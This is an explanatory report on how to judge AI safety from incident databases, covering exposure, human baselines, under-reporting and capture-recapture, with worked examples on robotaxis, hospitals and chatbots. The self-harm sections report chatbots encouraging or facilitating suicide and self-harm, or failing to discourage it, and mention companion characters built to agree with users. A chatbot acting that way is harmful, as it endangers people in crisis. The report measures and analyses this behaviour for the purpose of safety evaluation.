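# Judging the safety of AI systems from incident records: exposure, human baselines and rare events

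## What an incident count shows and what it leaves out

An incident record lists occasions when an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or came close to it. One entry might describe a driverless taxi that hit a cyclist, and another a lawyer who filed a brief full of court decisions that a chatbot had made up. Several organisations keep such lists, mostly from news reports, and people consult them to find out whether the technology is safe and whether it is getting safer.

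The number of entries in an incident record depends on how often a system fails, how much people use it, and how many of its failures they record, so the count alone does not show how safe the system is. Judging safety from the record means separating these three factors, finding a fair comparison, and working out what conclusions a handful of events can support.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or nearly caused harm, under a stated definition. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an incident, counted in units such as miles, conversations, decisions or program runs. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A fleet with 12 crashes in 3 million miles (invented figures) has an incident rate of 4 per million miles.

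Much of the work that people now hand to AI systems is work at which competent people sometimes fail. Careful drivers get hit from behind, good radiologists miss tumours, and lenders with sound judgement make some loans that go bad. For such tasks, the *human baseline*, which is the incident rate of specified people doing the same task under comparable conditions, is a more useful standard than zero failures. Nobody who does these tasks achieves zero failures, and the surest way to achieve it is to do nothing, as a bank could avoid defaults by never lending. The human baseline draws on the more general idea of a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases before anyone knows anything about the particular case. If 2% of loans of a certain kind default regardless of who approves them, an AI system whose loans of that kind default at 2% has done no worse than the lenders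 it replaced.

### Three factors behind one number

A simple identity connects the record to the world:

**reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

The *incident rate* is the number of harmful incidents per unit of exposure, and the *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident enters the record. Multiplying exposure by the incident rate gives the number of incidents that occurred, and multiplying that by the reporting probability gives the number recorded. This calculation holds on average, because actual counts vary by chance, and it assumes that every entry describes a real incident.

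An incident count can be very different from what it seems to measure. In one invented example, an AI system has 10 million uses in its first year and 40 million in its second.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harms per 100,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 | × ½ |
| Actual harms | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
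| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 | × 4 |

If the use of an AI system quadruples while the risk per use halves, the system harms twice as many people. If the share of harms that get reported also doubles, reports quadruple. A newspaper could truthfully print that figure, and most readers would conclude that the system had become much more dangerous, although each use is half as risky as before. A company that advertised only the falling rate would leave out the rise in the number of people harmed. Somebody deciding whether to use the system should care mostly about the rate, while a health ministry planning for the injured needs the total.

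Ten reports in 10 million uses and 40 reports in 40 million both come to 0.1 per 100,000, so the reported rate is the same in both years. Dividing reports by uses therefore does not reveal that the risk halved, because the share of incidents reported doubled.

No one can work out from the 40 reports alone which factors changed. If exposure and risk had stayed at their year-one levels and reporting had risen from 10% to 40%, there would also be 40 reports, with no additional harm. There would be 40 again if the risk per use had quadrupled and nothing else had changed. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, likewise gives four possible explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms: more frequent failures, better reporting, better detection or a doubling of deployment. Better reporting and better detection both raise the reporting probability, so his four explanations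 correspond to the three factors. He regards driverless cars as the one field of AI that largely escapes the problem, because their miles are logged and crash reports are mandatory.

### The two main public records

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026) recalls why he founded the AI Incident Database. He began work in late 2018 because aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures in order to improve, while companies building AI had no shared record of theirs and kept repeating the same mistakes. The database, open to the public since 2020, is a tool for learning. An engineer can use it to look up what has gone wrong with delivery robots, for example.

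Anyone may submit a report. Editors check it against a threshold of AI involvement and combine all news coverage of an event into a single numbered entry. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that the seven most frequent submitters, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for 70% of the 657 entries that existed in May 2024.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 incidents for 2025, the latest full-year total, up from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed under 100. These totals keep changing because editors of the AI Incident Database are still adding old events. They created 148 new entries between May and July 2026, including one for a wrongful arrest from June 2021, and by mid-November the newest entries on the database's front page had numbers above 1,800.

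The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the other large record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. A small model discards what looks irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. The same procedure runs again on the individual articles, and the majority label is used. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event matches one already on file. The monitor is meant to give policymakers evidence of actual harms as they occur. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor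 probably captures only a subset of events and does not independently verify the articles.

The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, and a *hazard* as one in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. The total on its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* combines the two. In early December 2026 that total was about 19,565, and the hazards listed that day included an interview in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction and a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes. For incidents alone, Stanford HAI gives 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, or roughly 3,900 a year. The combined number of incidents and hazards identified each day is also uncertain, because the methodology gives it as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

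One record holds 362 incidents for 2025, while another was growing at more than ten times that pace around the turn of that year. Both groups of compilers were looking at the same world, so the gap comes from where they looked, what they counted as incidents and how they grouped them. This suggests that much of any single total depends on how the incidents were collected.

The growth in recorded incidents is just as hard to interpret. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but there is no accompanying figure for how much the use of AI grew in the same period. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations about their own incidents. The share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. That rise is equally consistent with systems getting worse and with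 the same firms using much more AI.

The front page of the OECD monitor shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news events, and according to an undated note there, that percentage has fallen. Because the denominator is also a quantity of news, a burst of product launches would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

### Ranking companies by their incidents

The misreading of incident counts with the most commercial consequence is treating them as a safety ranking of companies. When Agarwal and Nene sorted the AI Incident Database by the organisation that deployed the system, Tesla came first with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Amazon had 21, OpenAI 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise 12. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study, found many of the same companies at the top. It merged three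 public databases into 9,001 distinct incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents. The matching excluded OpenAI because it did not file, but OpenAI had more incidents than any filer except Alphabet.

These are some of the most widely used technology companies in the world. Neither study gives usage figures, so neither can show that use explains the order. But a company with a billion users would come near the top of such a list even if its systems were unusually safe. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) likewise finds it unsurprising that the big firms are identified most often, given their market dominance.

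Dividing incidents by fleet size, even crudely, reverses the ranking of Tesla and Cruise. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Cruise recalled the software of its whole fleet after an accident in October 2023. That fleet had 950 vehicles, so Cruise's 12 incidents come to a little more than one per hundred cars. Tesla had several million cars on the road, so its 39 incidents come to roughly one per hundred thousand, about a thousandth of Cruise's rate. This second ranking is also unreliable. A car is a poor unit of exposure here because a robotaxi drives itself all day through a dense city, while many Tesla owners rarely switch on driver assistance. A robotaxi collision in San Francisco in 2023 was also far more likely to make the news than a scrape involving a private car. Correcting for only one of these factors, exposure or news coverage, can change an estimate a lot without making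 it more accurate.

Incident counts by company are also distorted because reports often don't identify the AI developer. According to Booth, the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told him that when a deepfake scam circulates on Facebook, reports name Meta but not the tool that made the fake. The incident is then counted under Meta and not under the tool's developer.

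Rankings by country or period fail in the same way. About fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the number is high because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. The reporting probability for Kosovo jumped because one editor took an interest. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

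### Why the missing denominator is easy to overlook

Part of the trouble is *base-rate neglect*, psychologists' term for giving too little weight to how common an outcome is when you have a description of the particular case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated it in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave people short personality sketches and told them that each came from a pool of 100 professionals. One group heard that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same answers when asked how likely it was that a given sketch described an engineer, although the rules of probability require the odds to differ by a factor of more than five (7/3 against 3/7). People used the proportions sensibly when they had no sketch, but when they were given one written to be useless for telling the professions apart, they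 put the chance at about one half, whichever pool they had heard about.

An incident entry describes a particular case, often a harrowing one. The people in the experiment were at least given the proportions, whereas a reader of an incident database has to find them and may not notice that they are missing.

### What a bare count does establish

Incident records are still useful without exposure data, because a single well-documented entry proves that a failure mode exists. This is the use McGregor had in mind. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. If the report is accurate, such cars can fail in this way, and engineers can start testing for flooded roads immediately, without knowing how many miles the fleet has driven.

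A count also sets a lower bound on harm, because the probability that an incident is reported cannot exceed 100%. The bound depends on the entries being genuine and distinct. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, and many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". In the OECD's monitor, an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be entered as a separate event, which would count the same harm twice. Once an evaluator has removed the doubtful and duplicate entries, the remaining count is a lower bound, but the record alone doesn't provide an upper bound. Atherton told Booth that everything reported worldwide is only a fraction of what people experience.

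Dividing the minimum number of harms by exposure gives a minimum rate. In the invented example, this is 0.1 harms per 100,000 uses in both years, while the true rates are 1 and 0.5. The minimum is weak evidence of the true rate, but it can still show that a system is worse than people. If competent people doing the same task caused 0.05 harms per 100,000, with all their failures counted, the system would be worse than they are, however many of its own incidents went unreported. A minimum below the human rate doesn't show that a system is safer, because unrecorded harms could make it far more dangerous than people. Determining which is safer requires an estimate of the harms missing from the record, though a sufficiently grave incident may justify action before anyone has that estimate.

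## Defining the incident and measuring exposure

Calculating an incident rate first requires deciding what counts as an incident and what counts as an opportunity for one. The question "Are chatbots dangerous for suicidal people?" leaves both undefined. It could refer to deaths or bad advice, teenagers or people of all ages, one company's product or all of them, and each reading produces a different count.

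### Writing a countable question

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template, SORT, for such questions. The *Subject* is who or what is at risk, the *Opportunity* is what exposes the subject to the harm, the *Risk event* is the harm to count, and the *Timeframe* is the period. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The idea comes from PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), a checklist doctors use to turn a clinical problem into a question that research can answer.

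The middle column below paraphrases their question about chatbots. The right-hand column gives an invented alternative based on the same worry.

| Part | Counting bad replies | Counting injuries (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | US teenagers |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The teenager uses a companion chatbot every week |
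| Risk event | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them | The teenager attempts suicide after the chatbot encouraged it |
| Timeframe | A calendar year | A calendar year |

The first version counts conversations and bad replies, so one person can contribute many conversations, and a bad reply counts whether or not anybody got hurt. The second counts people and injuries. Both can be right even if chatbots improve on one and get worse on the other in the same year. It would be a mistake to take the incidents from one version and the exposure from the other, for example by dividing teenage suicide attempts by everybody's conversations.

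A question can also be too narrow to answer. If an evaluator searched an incident database for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, most results would be partial matches, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question should be broader.

### Four tiers of evidence

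With the question fixed, the evaluator needs an estimate of harm and an estimate of exposure for each period. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for these into four tiers:

- **Tier 1, direct measurement.** An authoritative source holds the number, as compulsory crash filings do for driverless cars.
- **Tier 2, proxies.** No source has the whole number, so the evaluator builds it from partial ones. Census data and a survey of how many people scammers reach would together give the number of people exposed to voice-clone fraud.
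- **Tier 3, expert judgement.** Published figures don't support even a rough estimate, and specialists give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4, abstention.** The evaluator declines to give a number. This applies when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when the experts cannot agree.

An incident rate is only as reliable as the less reliable of its two inputs, the count of harms and the estimate of exposure. If the exposure figure is a guess, the rate is also a guess, even when the count is exact.

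The same paper abstains on data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. From one year to the next, the telecoms company Verizon recorded a fall in breaches from 117 to 50 at firms with 1,000 or more employees, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in who sent Verizon their data. Nobody counts failed attacks, so the denominator is missing as well. The paper also abstains on wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match. Journalists and lawyers document a few of these arrests a year, but the state and local police forces that run most of the searches don't keep a systematic count of them.

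Abstaining from a safety judgment when data are missing is useful because a regulator can then see which data to demand. The usual alternative, treating missing data as an absence of harm, rewards whoever keeps the worst records.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Most uses of AI have no unit of exposure as obvious as a car's miles. For example, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But calculating a rate of unfair rejections requires the number of hiring decisions that the software influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

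Hospitals have the opposite difficulty, because there are several plausible units. Santoro lists three. The first is the *model output*, which is every risk score or alert the software generates, even if no clinician sees it. The second is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which the software recommends something and a clinician responds. The third and broadest is the *patient encounter* during which any AI system was active.

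Here are two invented hospitals, each of which treated 10,000 patients with AI software running and recorded harm to 20 of them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed patients | 20 | 20 |
| Model outputs | 4,000,000 | 500,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Harms per million outputs** | 5 | 40 |
| **Harms per 10,000 decisions** | 10 | 5 |
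| **Harms per 10,000 encounters** | 20 | 20 |

Hospital A looks eight times safer per output, Hospital B looks twice as safe per decision, and the two are equal per encounter. Hospital A looks safer per output because its software recalculates every patient's risk score around the clock.

Outputs are the worst of the three units for judging safety. A vendor could halve its incident rate by making the software run twice as often, and hospital records rarely let anyone trace an injury to one output among hundreds. Decisions are better because they are the point where the software can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't yet flag them, though better logging would solve that. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing records, but they give a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. Still, a patient choosing between these two hospitals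 should compare incident rates per encounter, since patients care about their chance of being hurt during a stay, not how many recommendations the software makes.

Santoro also wants exposure broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that the software serves badly. He points out that none of these rates shows that AI caused the harm, since some of the 20 patients in each hospital might have been harmed without AI too.

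### Estimating harmful replies about self-harm

The chatbot question in the first table shows how much construction a Tier 2 estimate can take. Mengesha and colleagues found no source that counts the relevant conversations, so they combined several:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. Straight lines fill in the months between.
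2. About 18% of those users are in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing by that share extends the estimate to all chatbots, and gives 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applied to everyone in step 3, that comes to about 51,000 people a week in January 2024.
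5. Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
6. From OpenAI's test results they inferred that ChatGPT gave an undesired reply in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. They applied these shares to every chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
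| With a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Rate per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On this estimate, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. "Conversation" is a loose term here, because Step 4 counts people per week. Someone who mentions suicide in ten chats on one day adds one to the total, while someone whose single chat spans three weeks can add three.

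Mengesha and colleagues also looked for a lower bound in the incident databases. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and a language model estimated that the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Only six of those entries concerned individual people. Nearly all of the total came from two composite entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The paper treats the rising count as consistent with its main estimate, but this is weak support because the count draws on the same kind of company statement as the estimate. With only two matches in 2024, an evaluator should abstain under the paper's own rule for database searches, which requires at least three full matches in each year.

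### The four trajectories

The framework then sorts the result by the direction of two trends, exposure and harm per unit of exposure, into one of four *trajectories*.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate rising** | *Escalating*: investigate urgently, perhaps regulate | *Concentrating*: protect the people still exposed |
| **Rate falling** | *Mitigating*: keep watching in case safeguards fail | *Receding*: continue the current approach |

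Chatbots and self-harm are labeled "mitigating", which describes the direction of the trends, not the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a concentrating trend at a high level of harm may need attention sooner than an escalating one at a low level.

Because every input is uncertain, they also run the classification many times with randomly varied numbers. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for both harm figures and 1.5 for both exposure figures. Each run compares the growth of harm, H, with the growth of exposure, E, between the two years. With the central estimates this gives:

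**change in rate = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁) = ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) ≈ 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59**

A negative number means the rate fell, and anything within 0.05 of zero counts as flat. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of runs, rises in 14% and stays flat in 4%. The classifier uses the difference between the falling and rising shares, about 68%, as its confidence in the direction. It divides only that 68% among the trajectories and labels the rest unclassifiable, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. Most of the 31.6% labelled unclassifiable is a deliberate penalty for disagreement between runs.

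The weights also depend heavily on factors that the analysts picked by rough judgement. If the factor for harm were 5 instead of 2, the unclassifiable weight would rise to about 62% and the mitigating weight would drop to about 26%. However, the runs vary harm and exposure independently, although here harm is exposure multiplied by a failure share. If the number of users is wrong, both figures are wrong by the same proportion and the rate doesn't change. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the three failure shares in step 6.

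Yearly totals also hide changes within a year. In January 2024 the estimate implies about 31,000 bad replies a week (60% of 51,000 conversations). Assuming straight-line growth in users, that rises to around 150,000 a week in July 2025. By December 2025 it is back to about 29,000, because the rate has fallen to 8%, although there are many more conversations. A reader who sees only the yearly totals of 2.4 million and then 4 million would conclude that harm was still growing at the end of 2025, when on the paper's own inputs it had fallen by about 80% since July. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

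### Testing the failure shares

OpenAI selected its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" (what real users type). On more than 1,000 of these difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automatic grader found the October version of GPT-5 compliant 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. Those rates are close to the 92% and 80% in the estimate. Applying them to all 12 million conversations probably overstates the number of bad replies.

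Suppose, with invented numbers, that one relevant conversation in twenty is as hard as the test, and that chatbots fail in 1% of the easier ones throughout. The overall failure rate in 2024 would then be about 4% instead of 60%, and the 2.4 million bad replies would fall to about 160,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, since OpenAI has published no absolute failure rate for real conversations. The 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore much too uncertain to quote as counts of harmful conversations.

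The downward trend is more reliable. If the tests exaggerate failures by the same factor in both years, the exaggeration cancels when one year's figure is divided by the other's. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this cancellation, but it is incomplete in the invented example. The failure share drops by about two thirds between the oldest and newest models, compared with 87% on the hard cases alone, because the easy conversations had little room to improve.

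Some direct evidence supports the last part of the fall. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about self-harm and suicide in real traffic had dropped by 65% since the August version of GPT-5, which is close to the 60% drop in the estimate's step from 20% to 8%. There is no similar check on the earlier and larger step, from 60% for GPT-4o to 20%. When clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a far smaller improvement than a fall from 60% to 8%. If chatbots had improved by the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onwards, the yearly rate would still have fallen, but by roughly 30% instead of 45%. However, OpenAI supplied all of this evidence about its own product, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings.

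OpenAI's later results also come from tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long self-harm scenarios designed to be challenging. In October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company reported about 99% compliance for its newer models in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. These results suggest continued progress, but the rate for real conversations is still missing.

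Extending ChatGPT's figures to other chatbots adds further uncertainty, which grew over the period as ChatGPT's share of use shrank. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and characters built to agree with the user may fail in different ways. In tests with simulated users in crisis, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found serious harm rates of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. These ranges overlap, so they are weak evidence that Claude is safer, but they give no reason to assume that all chatbots fail equally often.

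The wording of the risk event matters as much as the choice of chatbot, because the event covers both encouraging self-harm and failing to discourage it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and found 69 messages in which people expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. Chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. They discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, which leaves about 44% in which they did neither. Counting all of these as failures gives a rate more than four times as high as counting only the cases of encouragement or facilitation. The sample is small, and conversations chosen for a study of delusion are a poor guide to ordinary ones, but the gap shows why an evaluator should count the two kinds of failure separately.

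### What the 0.15% figure measures

Journalists often use OpenAI's 0.15% on its own. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) multiplied it by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week who express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. The multiplication is correct, but it combines a share from October 2025 with a user count from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). Neither that update nor the one in May gave a new share, so the calculation assumes the share stayed the same while the number of users grew.

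The figure counts people who revealed something to ChatGPT, regardless of how ChatGPT replied or what happened to them afterwards, so it is also not a rate of harm. In SORT terms, it belongs under Opportunity, not Risk event. A chatbot that responded perfectly every time could have the same 0.15% rate, or a higher one if more people came to trust it.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they turned to chatbots mainly because they feared burdening people close to them, being judged, or setting off consequences they couldn't control. Benefits were common across the group, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harm, including replies that facilitated suicide and growing reliance on the chatbot. So the 0.15% probably includes people whom ChatGPT helped and people whom it harmed, in unknown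 proportions. It also includes some who were never at risk, because OpenAI accepts false alarms in order to detect rare conversations.

To judge whether 0.15% is high, we could compare it with how often people in general think about suicide. That comparison is only fair if both figures cover the same period and the same people, and use the same definition.

A difference in time period alone can reverse the result of a comparison. Surveys commonly ask about the past year, while OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers a week. If the same people showed these signs every week, the annual figure would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be 7.8%, assuming that everybody used ChatGPT every week. An evaluator can't determine from the weekly figure alone where in that range the annual figure falls.

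ChatGPT's users live all over the world and may differ in age and health from the adults of any one country, so a national survey would need reweighting to match them. The definitions also differ. A survey asks people directly about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI's figure counts users who volunteered explicit signs of planning or intent that an automatic system detected. Many people who would report suicidal thoughts in a survey have never mentioned them to a chatbot, and many such thoughts involve no plan. OpenAI's statement itself uses two definitions, since its figure of 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs, while its figure of 0.05% of messages includes implicit ones.

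A sound comparison would ask ChatGPT users and similar non-users the same question about the same week. Even if more of the users were suicidal, that wouldn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that a free tool that is available at any hour and doesn't judge appeals to people who feel they are a burden. Such people would raise the rate among users even if ChatGPT only helped them. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to follow similar users and non-users over time and compare how many in each group get worse.

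## Correcting for missed, over-reported and wrongly flagged incidents

Even with an exact exposure figure, the incident rate is wrong if the incident count is wrong. Records miss some incidents, count others twice and include events that were not incidents. An evaluator can partly correct these errors, but only with information from outside the record, such as a second source or a test of how often a detector makes mistakes.

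### Six stages between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel that incidents must pass through to enter a public database. An incident that fails at any stage never appears there. The examples on the right are illustrations.

| Stage | What has to happen | A harm that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Software unfairly rejects a job applicant, who never learns why |
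| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI was involved | A doctor follows a faulty risk score and blames the disease |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes the chat that contained the bad advice |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company settles a complaint in confidence |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local paper in a small language covers the case |
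| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The harm builds up over years, with no single event to enter |

The losses compound from stage to stage. To use invented figures, if 80% of incidents got through each of six stages, about 26% would reach the database. If 50% got through each stage, fewer than 2% would. Two kinds of harm that happen equally often could therefore differ seventeenfold in how often they appear in the record.

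A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates is likely to get through all six stages. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. Comparing the recorded numbers of robotaxi crashes and credit-scoring harms would show very little about which is more common.

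Companies' own accounts could fill some of the gaps, but they rarely reach the AI Incident Database. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. These were based on 4,743 reports, mainly from the news and trade press. The database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

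### News-based counts against compulsory reports

Researchers can check a news-based count against a fuller record in California, where companies that test driverless cars must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, with penalties if they don't. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the 75 driverless-vehicle incidents they found in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025.

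The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which the paper calls 85 months, although those dates span only 74. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because when Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the correlation was never higher than 0.199 or statistically significant.

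They also used a fixed rule to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and recent trend of incidents. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and from how often each phase came up in each source, the expected share was 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

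**kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the database's phases were almost useless as a guide to California's.

Part of this result follows from the method. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the rule puts such months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so its data never fell into that phase and the two datasets could not match in those months. By the paper's count, 39 months remain. The phases matched in 13 of them, and about 8 matches would be expected by chance. Agreement in those months is still weak, but better than the overall figure of 0.062 would lead one to expect.

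The two sources also cover different events. The 75 incidents include some from outside California, crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. A stricter test would limit both sources to incidents involving driverless cars in California. Without that limit, the low agreement reflects differences in scope as well as journalists' choices about what to cover.

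Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023 shows the effect of news coverage more directly. Afterwards, its collisions in the California reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, driverless-vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the database alone would have given no sign that Cruise, the largest source of new collisions after Waymo, had stopped driving.

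Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by California's mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per million miles each month, which would add up to a large drop over four years. However, if the true rate had stayed constant, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time (p = 0.274), and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%. They take the fall as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but a constant rate fits these data nearly as well, and the calculation divides incidents from several jurisdictions by California's miles alone.

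Reading the news reports was more informative than counting them. Abraham and colleagues could identify Waymo's early testing in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023 from the text of the entries. They read the entries after the events, so it is unclear how well a panel of experts would have done at the time. Still, their result suggests that an evaluator with only news reports should use them to learn what changed in the world, and put little trust in the monthly totals.

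### Estimating missed incidents from two sources

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. Analysts can apply it to AI incidents when two sources cover the same kind of event over the same period.

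Suppose that source A lists 60 incidents, source B lists 40, and 12 appear in both (invented numbers). A contains 12 of B's 40 incidents, which is 30%. If B's incidents are typical, A has also found about 30% of all incidents, so its 60 imply a total of 200:

**estimated total = (A × B) / both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200**

Together the lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are missing from both.

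The formula assumes that the sources are *independent*, meaning that an incident's presence in A doesn't change its chance of being in B. News-based sources aren't independent, because they all tend to pick up the stories that the press covers most. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same articles. The next table shows how large the resulting error can be, again with invented numbers.

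| | Actual incidents | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily covered | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Barely covered | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| **Total** | **440** | **60** | **40** | **12** |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula again gives 200, but there are 440 incidents. An evaluator who can sort the incidents by press coverage can apply the formula to each row separately, which gives the correct 40 and 400. The estimate of 400 depends on only two matches, though. With one match it would be 800, and with three it would be 267.

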